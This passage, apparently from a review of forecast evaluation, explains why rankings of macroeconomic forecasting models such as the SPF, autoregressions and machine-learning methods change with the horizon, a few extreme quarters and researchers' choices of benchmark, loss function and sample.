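Forecasters can also differ in what they know, and knowledge of current conditions becomes less useful at longer horizons. Stark compared the SPF's median forecasts of US output growth from 1985 to 2007 with those of an autoregression re-estimated each quarter on the latest 60 quarters, using only data available at the time. The table shows Shin and Schor's replication, scored against the first release of the data. The autoregression is the iterated version, and its RMSE is calculated from the survey's RMSE and the ratio. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two forecasts were equally accurate.

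| Horizon | Survey RMSE | Autoregression RMSE | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter (h = 0) | 1.40 | 1.74 | 0.806 | 0.020 |
| h = 1 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 0.925 | 0.443 |
| h = 2 | 1.77 | 1.80 | 0.986 | 0.863 |
| h = 3 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 0.994 | 0.911 |
| h = 4 | 1.76 | 1.79 | 0.981 | 0.711 |

The autoregression is about as inaccurate for the current quarter as for a year ahead, so almost all of the change in the ratio comes from the survey becoming less accurate. The survey's average squared error is 35 percent lower than the autoregression's in the current quarter, 14 percent lower in the next, and about 1 percent lower at h = 3.

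The survey's timing is a likely reason, because panelists have already seen some monthly data for the current quarter when they reply. Stark checked this for unemployment, which the government reports monthly, by adding the latest monthly figures to the autoregression. The survey's advantage then shrank considerably.

Garciga and Knotek (2017), in *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, found almost the same decline over 100 quarters from 1992 to 2016. Against a two-lag autoregression, the survey's ratios were 0.82 for the current quarter, 0.91 for the next and 0.97 for the one after. Only the current-quarter difference was significant at the 10 percent level. The two studies share the years 1992 to 2007, so the second is only partly independent evidence.

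In both studies the survey's advantage shrinks at these horizons but does not reverse. The ranking against the benchmark does reverse for one of Garciga and Knotek's own models. They fitted a one-lag autoregression to private domestic final purchases (consumption plus business and housing investment) and used its forecasts of that series as forecasts of GDP growth. The ratios were 0.95, 1.01 and 1.03. When they instead regressed GDP growth directly on the growth of purchases, the ratios were 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99.

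A likely explanation is that the first method assumes GDP and private purchases grow at the same average rate. If they do not, its forecasts are biased at every horizon. In the current quarter, the signal in purchases more than offsets the bias, but further ahead the signal fades and the bias remains. No improvement on the benchmark in either set of ratios is statistically significant, so the example illustrates this mechanism but does not prove it.

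### Different predictors at different horizons

If models rely on different kinds of information, their ranking may change as that information becomes more or less useful. Goulet Coulombe examined which predictors his LGB+ method relied on to forecast unemployment between 2007 and 2019. He randomly shuffled each predictor's values, recalculated the forecasts and recorded how much their average squared error rose.

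In forecasts one quarter ahead, unemployment's own past values mattered most by far. New claims for unemployment benefits also helped, as expected, because people file claims before they appear in the unemployment rate. Two quarters ahead, the most important predictor was a survey measure of banks' willingness to lend, followed by the gap between interest rates on commercial paper (short-term company debt) and Treasury bills, and then households' financial assets. Past unemployment had only a modest role.

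The rankings changed too, though only at the longest horizon. LGB+ was designed to capture simple linear patterns such as persistence. Its unemployment forecasts were well ahead of those from TabPFN, the pre-trained neural network, at one quarter (RMSE ratios of 0.67 and 0.84) and two quarters (0.71 and 0.87). At four quarters, TabPFN was well ahead, with a ratio of 0.72 compared with 0.87 for LGB+. Goulet Coulombe expected the advantage of LGB+ to fade at longer horizons, where linear persistence matters less.

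The shift toward financial predictors makes economic sense, because tighter credit takes time to cause job losses. But the evaluation period includes the 2008 financial crisis, which may have made credit indicators look more useful than they usually are. After the pandemic, the two-quarter LGB+ forecasts did much worse than the autoregression, with a ratio of 1.69, and shuffling many of the predictors would have improved the forecasts. Importance scores also describe what a particular fitted model used. If two predictors move together, the model may use either one, so a change in importance between horizons doesn't necessarily mean the underlying economic relationship changed.

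### How far ahead forecasts are informative

The main objection to this explanation is that economists know too little about the distant future for one good model to be much better than another. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, call a forecast uninformative if its expected squared error is no smaller than the variance of the outcome, which means the long-run mean would do at least as well. They examined how far ahead the average forecasts from Consensus Economics, which polls professional forecasters, were informative for seven large economies and the euro area. Their sample covered up to 79 quarters from 1996 to 2016, with forecasts up to six quarters ahead.

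Breitung and Knüppel used two tests to find how far ahead forecasts are informative. One compares the average squared forecast error with the variance of the outcomes, and the other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. For quarterly GDP growth, counting the current quarter as zero, the median limit was 1.5 quarters on the first test and 2 on the second. For the United States it was 2 on both. The median for inflation was 3 quarters, but inflation was measured as the price change over a whole year, and forecasters already know part of that change. Breitung and Knüppel concluded that forecasts of key macroeconomic variables are barely informative beyond two to four quarters.

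The SPF's large and steady lead over no change, with an RMSE ratio of 0.74 even four quarters ahead, is compatible with its forecasters knowing almost nothing about growth a year ahead. When a series has little persistence, φ^h is close to zero, so the average squared error of no change is close to 2s². Predicting the long-run mean would then give an RMSE ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71.

Some of the limits may be too short, because the tests can miss weak information. In one set of simulations, Breitung and Knüppel generated data from an AR(1), for which a forecaster who knew the coefficients would have some information at every horizon. The tests correctly found all four horizons informative in only 1 to 3 percent of cases. The same simulations show how having to estimate the coefficients reduces accuracy. The forecasts came from an equation of the right form, with coefficients first estimated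 on 100 observations. With 50 forecasts to evaluate, their average squared error was 0.88 times the variance of the outcomes at one step ahead, but 1.03, 1.06 and 1.07 times at two, three and four steps. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasts, because the benchmark is the mean of the evaluation period, which nobody could have known in advance.

The limit also depends on the variable and the circumstances. When Breitung and Knüppel included the quarters affected by large changes in Japan's sales tax, which the government announces well in advance, forecasts of Japanese inflation were informative at least six quarters ahead.

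Beyond the limit, rankings become much less reliable. As forecasts lose information, good ones stay closer to the long-run mean, and different models' predictions become more alike. Suppose model B explains 10 percent of the variance of growth, model A uses part of the same information and explains 5 percent, and both use their information efficiently. Over 40 quarters of non-overlapping forecasts, A would rank first by luck about 23 percent of the time. If both forecasts moved only half as much around the mean, B would explain 2.5 percent and A 1.25 percent. The average loss differential would fall to a quarter, but its standard deviation would fall only by about half. The chance of a wrong ranking would rise to 36 percent, and the sample needed to detect the difference with 80 percent power would rise from about 580 quarters to almost 2,500.

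This applies only to forecasts that settle toward the mean. The no-change forecast does not settle toward it, and models with too many imprecisely estimated coefficients may not either. In the US growth comparison, the factor-augmented autoregression was far less accurate than the benchmark at both two and four quarters. So economists may be able to identify a poor model at long horizons even when they cannot rank the good ones.

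Breitung and Knüppel's limit of two quarters for informative US forecasts corresponds to h = 3 for a model that counts from the last quarter of data. Goulet Coulombe's four-quarter comparison of growth forecasts is beyond that limit, so the order of the closely matched leaders there is probably close to arbitrary. Kernel ridge regression falls in the ranking between one and two quarters, which is within the limit, so a real difference between the models is more plausible there.

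## The case that a few unusual quarters decide the ranking

One model may forecast better in recessions and another in ordinary times, whereas both explanations so far treat the gap in accuracy between two models at a given horizon as constant over the evaluation sample. A full-sample ranking averages over both kinds of quarter, so the winner depends on how many of each the sample contains. Squared error gives so much weight to large misses that two or three quarters can decide which model ranks higher.

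### How two quarters can reverse a ranking

This invented example has 40 quarterly loss differentials, *d*, between models A and B, where a positive value favours B. In the 38 ordinary quarters, *d* is 1 in 24 cases and −1 in 14. In the two recession quarters, it is −8 and −6. The t-statistics assume that the differentials are uncorrelated over time.

| Sample | Sum of *d* | Average *d* | t-statistic | More accurate model |
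|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 quarters | −4 | −0.10 | −0.34 | A |
| Without the two recession quarters | 10 | 0.26 | 1.66 | B |

B was more accurate in 24 of the 40 quarters but ranks second.

When two forecasts both miss badly, a small difference between them can produce a large *d*, which is A's squared error minus B's. Suppose growth is −8 percent in a recession quarter, and A forecast −4.5 and B forecast −3.5. The squared errors are 12.25 and 20.25, so *d* is −8. If A misses by one point in an ordinary quarter and B is exactly right, *d* is 1. The forecasts are one point apart in both quarters, but the gap counts eight times as much in the recession.

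The same two quarters can affect each horizon differently. One quarter ahead, A's forecasts may have reflected early signs of the downturn that B's did not. Four quarters ahead, both models may have failed to predict it, and if their forecasts were similar, *d* would be close to zero in those quarters. A would then rank first at one quarter and B at four, even if their relative accuracy in ordinary quarters was the same at both horizons.

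If a reversal disappears when the forecasts are scored by absolute error, a few large misses probably caused it. In the recession quarter above, the absolute errors are 3.5 and 4.5, so the difference is only −1. In Goulet Coulombe's pre-pandemic growth forecasts, LightGBM loses to the autoregression one quarter ahead and narrowly beats it two quarters ahead by RMSE, but by mean absolute error it loses at both horizons, with ratios of 1.12 and 1.09. Kernel ridge regression wins one quarter ahead and loses two quarters ahead on either measure, so its reversal remains.

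### Predictors that stop working

Rossi's survey *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (2021) cites work by Stock and Watson from 1996 and 2003 that found unstable forecasting relationships in a wide variety of macroeconomic and financial series. She describes a 2008 study by Goyal and Welch of models that forecast stock returns. Most of the models that had done well in the past, especially around the oil shocks of the early 1970s, later forecast worse than the historical average. Ng and Wright, whom she also cites, found that the predictors that would have helped forecast the 2007–09 recession differed from those that help in normal times.

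Relative accuracy can change even if the economy's structure does not. Suppose growth next quarter equals β times a predictor, such as a credit spread, plus noise with variance σ², and the predictor has mean zero and variance *v*. A forecaster who knows β has an expected squared error of σ², while one who always predicts average growth has σ² + β²*v*. Using the predictor therefore reduces expected squared error by β²*v*, which is larger when the predictor varies more. With β fixed at 1 and σ² at 4, if *v* rises from 0.2 in calm years to 8 in a crisis, the ratio of the first forecaster's expected squared error to the second's falls from 0.95 to 0.33. Rossi uses examples of this kind to argue that economists should check whether relative accuracy has changed, since a test for breaks in a model's coefficients can miss it.

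She also objects that if researchers search through many predictors, some will predict well by luck and then stop, which looks just like a change of regime.

### Recessions and expansions

Chauvet and Potter (2013) scored forecasts of US growth separately for recessions and expansions. Siliverstovs (2017) reports in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* that their sample ran from 1992 to 2010 and their benchmark was a two-lag autoregression. All the models had larger errors in recessions. None was clearly better than the benchmark in expansions, and only two sets of forecasts were significantly better in recessions: those from a factor model that allows for switches between recession and expansion, and those from the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. Several other elaborate models did no better than the autoregression, or did worse.

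Siliverstovs repeated the exercise with a model that combines GDP with twelve monthly indicators. Only 14 of the 107 quarters in his sample, which ran from 1985 to 2011, were recession quarters, but most of the model's advantage came from them. His later paper, *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (2021), reports that the model reduced RMSE by up to 22 percent over the whole sample and almost 60 percent in recessions. If the model and the benchmark were equally accurate in expansions, these figures imply that 13 percent of the quarters produced almost half of the benchmark's total squared error.

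The later paper examines the New York Fed's nowcast, a weekly estimate of growth in the current or next quarter. The sample has 74 quarters, from 2002Q1 to 2020Q2, and Siliverstovs counts nine as recession quarters. In recessions, the nowcast's average squared error was about 90 percent lower than the benchmark's, but in expansions the nowcast was at best about as accurate as predicting the historical average.

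The pandemic shows how one quarter can count differently at different horizons. In early March 2020, the nowcasts for the second quarter did not predict a severe recession. They fell sharply from mid-April and came very close to the later estimate, an annualised fall of 31.7 percent. The error for that quarter is therefore very large if an economist scores the March nowcast, but small if they score the May one.

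Scoring recessions separately has a drawback, because nobody knows in advance which quarters will be recessions. A forecaster who always predicted a slump would do very well in a ranking based on recessions alone, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Reporting expansions alongside recessions helps, since the same forecaster would do badly in expansions. Another drawback is that the 14 recession quarters in the 1985–2011 sample come from just three recessions, with half from the last one, so they provide much less evidence about which model does better in a downturn than 14 separate observations would.

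### Before and after the pandemic

Goulet Coulombe's second evaluation period for GDP growth has 13 quarters, from 2022Q1 to 2025Q1. The table gives ratios to the four-lag autoregression, and for the longest horizon it also gives absolute errors.

| Forecaster | RMSE, h = 1 | RMSE, h = 2 | RMSE, h = 4 | Mean absolute error, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-augmented autoregression | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
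| Ridge regression | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.11 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Random forest | 1.06 | 1.21 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| LightGBM | 1.40 | 1.29 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| LGB+ | 1.07 | 1.17 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| LGB+, alternating version | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Neural network | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| TabPFN | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| SPF | 1.20 | 1.31 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

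Only ridge regression beats the autoregression at one or two quarters. At four quarters, all but the factor-augmented autoregression beat it, with ratios from 0.53 to 0.88. It is more likely that the autoregression failed at four quarters than that eight such different forecasters all gained an advantage a year ahead that they lacked at shorter horizons.

When a benchmark makes a few very large errors, any rival that avoids them looks better by comparison. Suppose that over 13 quarters the benchmark's squared error is 4 in eleven quarters and 60 in the other two, while a rival's is 5 in those eleven and 10 in those two. The rival is less accurate in eleven quarters, but its RMSE ratio to the benchmark is 0.68, compared with 1.12 if the other two quarters are excluded.

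The autoregression's failure seems to come from its inputs. Its four-quarter forecast for 2022Q1 uses growth from 2020Q2 to 2021Q1, which includes both the pandemic collapse and the rebound, and its forecast for 2022Q2 still includes the rebound. Its one- and two-quarter forecasts for those two quarters use neither. The factor-augmented version relies on the same four lags, which would explain why it did no better. The other columns also fit this explanation. The four-quarter ratios are much closer to 1 for absolute error than for squared error, and no forecaster's DM statistic at that horizon is much above 1.

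Goulet Coulombe warns about this effect for unemployment and industrial production, but for inflation he describes the opposite. Data from the 1970s had given the autoregression a high estimate of inflation's persistence, so it did unusually well after 2021 and its rivals looked bad by comparison. The SPF's one-quarter-ahead error ratio to the autoregression rose from 0.86 before the pandemic to 1.59 after it.

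For GDP one quarter ahead, the factor-augmented autoregression and LightGBM were the two least accurate forecasters both before and after the pandemic. Among the other eight, I found no sign that the earlier leaders kept their lead. The correlation between the two periods' rankings is −0.37, which is compatible with no relationship given so few forecasters. The SPF fell from fourth of ten to eighth.

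Some of this was probably a real change rather than luck. Goulet Coulombe traces part of the models' trouble to indicators such as the production of nondurable materials, which has usually fallen sharply before recessions. It fell after interest rates rose in 2022, but the expected recession did not follow.

### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2010) devised the fluctuation test to tell real changes in relative accuracy from noise. The economist calculates a version of the DM statistic for a window of *m* consecutive quarters:

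F = (sum of *d* in the window) ÷ (√*m* × σ̂)

Here σ̂ is the square root of the estimated long-run variance of *d* over the full sample. The economist moves the window forward one quarter at a time, recalculates F and takes its largest absolute value. A large value is more likely to occur by chance across many windows than in a single test, so the critical value is higher. At the 5 percent level, it is 3.01 if the window covers 30 percent of the sample, compared with 1.96 for a single large-sample DM test.

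Rossi applies the fluctuation test to monthly forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. One model predicts the change from the difference between British and American interest rates, and the other predicts no change. Over the full sample, their average squared errors are almost identical (0.0249 and 0.0245), and the usual tests show no significant difference. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s but not later.

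The test works less well for very short episodes. With 40 forecasts, a 30 percent window covers 12 quarters, so a two-quarter recession fills only a sixth of it. The recession would fill more of a smaller window, but in Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, the test with a window of 10 percent of the sample too often rejected equal accuracy when it was true.

Extreme quarters also inflate the standard error. Suppose one quarter's differential, D, is so large that the others hardly matter. The average over P quarters is about D/P. The standard deviation is about D/√P, so the standard error of the average is also about D/P. The DM statistic is therefore about 1, however large D is. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) proves this result for large samples. In the fluctuation test, the same quarter gives F = √(P/*m*),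 or about 1.8 when the window *m* is 30 percent of P, far below the critical value of 3.01.

### Instability that lasts only a few quarters

Iacone and colleagues compare the SPF's current-quarter forecasts of nominal GDP (GDP before adjusting for inflation) with a forecast of zero growth, which should be easy to beat. From 2000 to 2019, the survey's RMSE was 0.37 and the naive forecast's was 1.66, a ratio of 0.22. The DM statistic was −7.27, where a negative value means the survey was more accurate. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 improved the ratio to 0.16, because the survey tracked the collapse and rebound well. But the DM statistic shrank in magnitude to −1.92, just short of the 5 percent critical value of 2.03, and the fluctuation test no longer rejected equal accuracy. The RMSEs imply that those three quarters, out of 83, account for about four fifths of the survey's total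 advantage.

They propose two alternatives. One is the S test, which Andrews developed in 2003 and which is for episodes whose dates the economist knows beforehand. It measures how far *d* in the suspect quarter is from its average, squares the distance, and compares the result with the squared distances in the other quarters. If the suspect quarter's squared distance exceeds 95 percent of the others, the test rejects stability at the 5 percent level. An episode of several quarters is compared with other runs of the same length. For the three pandemic quarters, the basic version of the statistic was 7,576, against a critical value of 10.9.

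The MAX procedure is for episodes whose exact dates are unknown. The economist splits the sample into an earlier period assumed to be stable and a later one to monitor, and finds the largest absolute value of *d* in each. If nothing has changed, the overall maximum is equally likely to fall in any quarter, so the chance that it falls in the last three of 83 is 3/83, or 3.6 percent. In the survey comparison, the largest value was 6.03 before 2020 and 96.84 in 2020.

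Iacone and colleagues compared the four tests in simulations with 80 forecasts. Two forecasters each observe a predictor with some measurement noise, and one forecaster's noise variance is several times higher for part of the sample. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5 percent level.

| When one forecaster is worse | Noise variance | DM | Fluctuation | S | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
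| All 80 quarters | 4 times | 100% | 99% | 5% | 6% |
| Last 20 quarters | 4 times | 55% | 88% | 15% | 15% |
| Last quarter only | 4 times | 5% | 3% | 43% | 34% |
| Last quarter only | 8 times | 3% | 2% | 67% | 61% |

No single test does well in every case. The S test and MAX procedure can show that the gap in accuracy was unusual in a particular quarter, but unlike the DM test, they can't show which model is better overall. They also assume that the volatility of *d* is roughly constant throughout the stable period, so an ordinary rise in volatility could trigger them.

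Iacone and colleagues recommend excluding short periods of extreme instability from the evaluation. This gives a clearer answer about ordinary times, but here it also removes the quarters when the survey was most useful. A central bank that cares most about avoiding disastrous forecasts would want to know about those quarters, even though three such quarters are too few to show how the survey would do in the next crisis.

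### Forecast gains as investment returns

Goulet Coulombe keeps every quarter but looks at how steady a model's advantage is. He treats the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss as a return, *r*, like the return on an investment, and applies measures that investors use to adjust for risk:

- Sharpe ratio = (average of *r*) ÷ (standard deviation of *r*)
- Sortino ratio = (average of *r*) ÷ √(sum of squared negative returns ÷ P)
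- Maximum drawdown = largest fall in the running total of *r* from an earlier peak, with the total starting at zero

The Sharpe ratio penalizes all variation, while the Sortino ratio penalizes only quarters in which the model does worse than the benchmark. Maximum drawdown depends on the order of the quarters, so it picks up long losing streaks. In this invented example, two models have the same average gain over five quarters and therefore the same MSE:

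| Gains by quarter | Average | Sharpe | Sortino | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 4.47 | 0.1 |
| 2, −1, 3, −4, 1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 4.0 |

The next table shows where the SPF ranked among the ten forecasters of GDP growth.

| Period | Horizon | Average gain | Sharpe | Sortino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007Q2–2019Q4 | h = 1 | 4th | 1st | 2nd |
| 2007Q2–2019Q4 | h = 2 | Tied 1st | 1st | 1st |
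| 2007Q2–2019Q4 | h = 4 | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| 2022Q1–2025Q1 | h = 1 | 8th | 8th | 8th |
| 2022Q1–2025Q1 | h = 2 | 9th | 7th | 8th |
| 2022Q1–2025Q1 | h = 4 | 8th | Tied 6th | 8th |

Before the pandemic, adjusting for risk improved the survey's ranking and made it more consistent across horizons. Goulet Coulombe concludes that professional forecasters are hard to beat because they rarely fail badly. The GDP growth results from the later period do not support that conclusion, although 13 quarters are weak evidence either way.

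Sharpe ratios can mislead when the average gain is negative. At two quarters in the later period, random forest lost less to the autoregression on average than the survey did, but its Sharpe ratio was worse (−0.95 against −0.84). Its losses varied less, so its negative average was divided by a smaller standard deviation, which made the ratio more negative.

The Sharpe ratios also hint at how concentrated the four-quarter gains after the pandemic were. The ratio would be 0.53 if three of the 13 quarters had supplied equal gains and the rest none, and 0.41 if only two had. Eight of the ten forecasters have ratios between 0.46 and 0.59. This is consistent with two or three quarters supplying most of the gains, though other patterns could produce the same ratios.

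The main objection is that economists estimate these ratios from the same few quarters. If the gains are independent and normal, the survey's Sharpe ratio of 0.47 over 51 quarters has a standard error of about 0.15, while its lead over kernel ridge regression at the one-quarter horizon is only 0.03. Correlation over time adds to the uncertainty. If the gains were uncorrelated, the survey's DM statistic would equal its Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of quarters, or 3.4. The reported statistic, which allows for correlation, is only 1.56. Goulet Coulombe calls the post-pandemic ratios suggestive rather than precise.

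The Sortino ratio is especially fragile because its denominator depends only on the quarters in which a forecaster does worse than the benchmark. A forecaster can therefore look safe just because the sample contains no quarter of the kind it handles badly. For example, suppose the pre-pandemic sample had included one more quarter, in which the survey's squared error at the one-quarter horizon exceeded the autoregression's by the autoregression's average squared error. The survey's average gain would have fallen only from 19 to 17 percent of that average, but its Sortino ratio would have fallen from 1.80 to 0.96.

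## The case that researchers' choices create the reversals

An economist who compares two forecasting models makes many choices that readers of the results rarely see. If there are three possible sets of predictors, three lag lengths and three start dates for the evaluation, plus two options each for the transformation, estimation window, benchmark, data vintage and loss function, the comparison has 864 versions, most of them defensible. On this view, many reversals arise because economists ran different versions, or because one of them ran several and published the most striking.

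Some of these choices would change the ranking even with unlimited data, because they change what the economist is measuring. Others matter because the models are so close in accuracy that small changes reorder them. An economist who tries enough versions will find one in which a favoured model wins by luck.

### Predictors and lags

*Real-Time GDP Nowcasting in a Data-Rich Mixed-Frequency Environment* (Karagiannakis, 2025) compares more than 70 specifications from 13 classes of machine-learning method, along with standard econometric models, in forecasting US GDP growth from 2003Q1 to 2021Q1. Karagiannakis made each forecast at the end of a quarter, before the government had published that quarter's GDP. The table shows the RMSEs of some of the models, each divided by the RMSE of a one-lag autoregression. The factor models are factor-augmented autoregressions with one or two composite indices.

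| Specification | Current quarter | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth (the average of past growth) | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Factor model, two indices from all predictors | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Factor model, one index from preselected predictors | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Factor model, two indices from preselected predictors | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Ridge regression, monthly data averaged by quarter | 0.66 | 0.91 |
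| Ridge regression, each month entered separately | 0.62 | 0.91 |

With quarterly averages, ridge regression is less accurate than the first factor model for the current quarter and more accurate for the next. When Karagiannakis entered each month of the same indicators separately, ridge regression was more accurate at both horizons, so the reversal disappeared. The one-index model is clearly more accurate than constant growth for the current quarter and clearly less accurate for the next, but adding a second index almost eliminates that difference.

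Chu and Qureshi (2021), in *Comparing Out-of-Sample Performance of Machine Learning Methods...*, varied the predictors of US GDP growth more drastically. They used 224 quarterly indicators, then nine strong ones from that set, then those nine plus a daily index of business conditions. They forecast one to four quarters ahead and recalculated each method's errors over about 140 overlapping stretches of data.

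| Predictors | Best one quarter ahead | Best further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 224 indicators | No clear winner between lasso and tree-based methods | Random forest |
| Nine indicators | Ridge regression and lasso | Random forest and a factor model |
| Nine plus the business conditions index | A factor model and lasso | A regression that uses the index's monthly values |

With 224 indicators, ridge regression did worse than two methods that build decision trees in sequence, but with nine indicators it beat both when forecasting one quarter ahead. Ridge regression keeps every predictor, so weak ones can add noise to its forecasts. Lasso, another form of linear regression, can drop predictors by setting their coefficients to zero.

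Chu and Qureshi judged the results from plots and ran no significance tests, because they doubted that GDP growth is stable enough for the usual tests. Each stretch of their data covers about 100 quarters and shares all but one of them with the next stretch, so the 140 stretches provide far less evidence than 140 independent samples would. The large differences between methods are credible, but some of the small ones in the table could be due to chance.

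### Levels and growth rates

Forecasts of GDP growth for each of the next two quarters imply a forecast of the level of GDP two quarters from now. If the growth forecasts are one percentage point too high in both quarters, the level forecast is about two percent too high. If they are one point too high and then one point too low, the level forecast is about right. Both sets of growth forecasts have errors of the same size, but the second set forecasts the level more accurately.

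Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean square forecast errors*, showed that such transformations can change which model has the lower MSE. In this invented example, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are a model's errors in forecasting growth one and two quarters ahead. In logarithms, the error in the level is *e*₁ after one quarter and *e*₁ + *e*₂ after two. The MSE for the level at two quarters is therefore

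average of *e*₁² + average of *e*₂² + 2 × (average of *e*₁*e*₂)

Suppose the average of *e*₁*e*₂ is 0.4 for model A, whose errors tend to have the same sign, and zero for model B.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE one quarter ahead, growth or level | 1.0 | 1.1 | A |
| MSE two quarters ahead, growth | 1.2 | 1.3 | A |
| MSE two quarters ahead, level | 3.0 | 2.4 | B |
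| Determinant, growth or level | 1.04 | 1.43 | A |

An economist who scores growth rates finds A more accurate at both horizons, while one who scores levels finds that the ranking reverses between horizons. More data would not settle the disagreement, because they are scoring the same forecasts in different ways.

The last row shows the measure that Clements and Hendry proposed, which is the determinant of a matrix of the average squares and products of the errors at all horizons. For two horizons, it equals the product of the two MSEs minus the square of the average product of the errors. For A, that is 1.0 × 1.2 − 0.4² = 1.04 with growth rates and 1.0 × 3.0 − 1.4² = 1.04 with levels. The measure is the same either way because it includes only the part of the second error that the first does not predict.

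Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations*, review the objections to the measure. Engle, among others, complained that it gives too much weight to one-step-ahead errors. If a model is correct and its coefficients are known, those errors alone determine the ranking at every horizon. Defenders reply that this no longer holds when economists have to estimate the coefficients or when the error variance changes over time.

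Granger pointed out that the determinant is zero whenever the number of variables times the number of horizons exceeds the number of forecasts. Hendry and Martinez simulated six forecasts of two variables at four horizons. The true value, after an adjustment for the number of horizons, was 1.21, but the usual estimate was zero. Their method gave 1.09, 0.35 or 0.02, depending on how they divided the observations between its two steps, so researchers who use it must make another choice. The problem is much milder for one series at three or four horizons with 40 forecasts.

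Fildes (1995), in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, argued that Clements and Hendry had ignored other important criteria and that their simulations had no obvious connection to real data. He also cited evidence that MSE is a poor basis for comparing methods, which would undermine any measure built on it.

A more practical objection is that a finance ministry needing to know the level of GDP in six months would do better with B in this example, regardless of the determinant. If users need only the level or only the growth rate, the economist should score that forecast. The determinant is more useful when nobody has a reason to prefer one over the other.

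A similar problem arises with variables that drift over time but stay close to each other, such as consumption and income. Christoffersen and Diebold (1998) showed in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting* that, at long horizons, a model that keeps such variables close together scores no better on standard accuracy measures than simple forecasts that treat each variable separately.

### Windows, start dates and sample splits

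The length of the estimation window can favour different models at different horizons. Suppose average growth fell from 4 to 2 percent ten years ago. An economist who estimates an autoregression on the last 80 quarters will put the average at about 3 percent, one point too high. If the slope is 0.5, the forecast gives that average a weight of 0.5 one quarter ahead and 0.94 four quarters ahead. The mistake adds 0.25 to the average squared error at one quarter and 0.88 at four.

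A 20-quarter window avoids the old data but gives less precise coefficient estimates. If the quarterly shocks have a variance of 4, this imprecision adds about 0.30 more to the expected squared forecast error than it does with the long window when forecasting one quarter ahead, and about 0.56 more at four quarters. The long window is more accurate at one quarter, but the short window is more accurate at four. If average growth had not changed, the long window would be more accurate at both horizons.

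The choice of evaluation period matters too. Chu and Qureshi found that, with nine predictors, a type of neural network had the lowest errors in several periods ending between 2009 and 2019, although it did not do well in general. An economist whose data ended in one of those years could have concluded that it was the most accurate method.

Economists have little formal guidance on where to split the data between estimation and evaluation. Suppose two models are equally accurate and their loss differentials are uncorrelated over time. An economist who tests them on the last 20, 40 and 80 quarters and reports only the most significant result will find a difference at the 5 percent level about 11 percent of the time.

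A Chicago Booth article summarises a method that Stefan Richter and Ekaterina Smetanina proposed to avoid choosing a single split. They argue that the usual search for the best model assumes that one model is always best. They track the models' relative performance over time and calculate two measures. One adds up how well each model has done in the past, and the other predicts which is likely to do better in future. The two can disagree, for instance if a model built up its lead decades ago and has since performed worse than its rival. Their approach removes an arbitrary decision but does not increase the small number of independent quarters.

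### Benchmarks

Changing the benchmark cannot reorder two models at a single horizon, because the economist divides both RMSEs by the same number. But it can change which models beat the benchmark. In Karagiannakis's results for the next quarter, all 20 models that use other predictors beat the one-lag autoregression, but only seven beat constant growth. A four-lag autoregression is even easier to beat than the one-lag version, with an RMSE 6 percent higher in the current quarter and 4 percent higher in the next.

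The choice of benchmark can also change the order of the models when economists average ratios across horizons, as Karagiannakis does for his overall ranking. In an invented example, model A has RMSEs of 1.00 and 2.00 at two horizons, and model B has 1.20 and 1.75.

| Benchmark's RMSEs | A's average ratio | B's average ratio | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 and 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.74 | B |
| 1.25 and 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | A |

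The second benchmark is more accurate at the first horizon, so a given difference between A and B there changes the ratio by more.

### Loss functions and data vintages

Suppose model A misses by one point in each of four quarters, while model B is right in three and misses by three points in the fourth. B is more accurate by mean absolute error (0.75 against 1), but A is more accurate by mean squared error (1 against 2.25).

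Karagiannakis's rankings also change with the error measure. Among 85 specifications, constant growth ranks 44th by average RMSE ratio and 21st by mean absolute error. Only one random forest is in the top 20 by RMSE, compared with five by absolute error. The evaluation includes 2020, and the one-lag autoregression's RMSE for the current quarter is 2.8 times its mean absolute error, compared with about 1.25 times if the errors were normally distributed. A few very large errors therefore have a large effect on the RMSE ranking.

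The differences are also small. The leader by RMSE has an average ratio of 0.88, the 20th specification has 0.90, and constant growth, in 44th place, has 0.92. The leader is a boosting method like LightGBM, but built from linear regressions instead of trees. It has the lowest RMSE in both the current quarter and the next, and it ranks second overall by absolute error. Some results therefore stay much the same under a different loss function, although the order further down changes.

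The choice of vintage interacts with the choice of loss function. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, studied what happens when the published figure measures the true one imperfectly. Suppose true growth is 2 percent, A forecasts 2 percent and B forecasts 1 percent. Also suppose the published figure is one point too low 80 percent of the time and four points too high 20 percent of the time, so its errors average zero.

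| Measure | A | B | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error against true growth | 0 | 1 | A |
| Expected absolute error against the published figure | 1.6 | 1.0 | B |
| Squared error against true growth | 0 | 1 | A |
| Expected squared error against the published figure | 4 | 5 | A |

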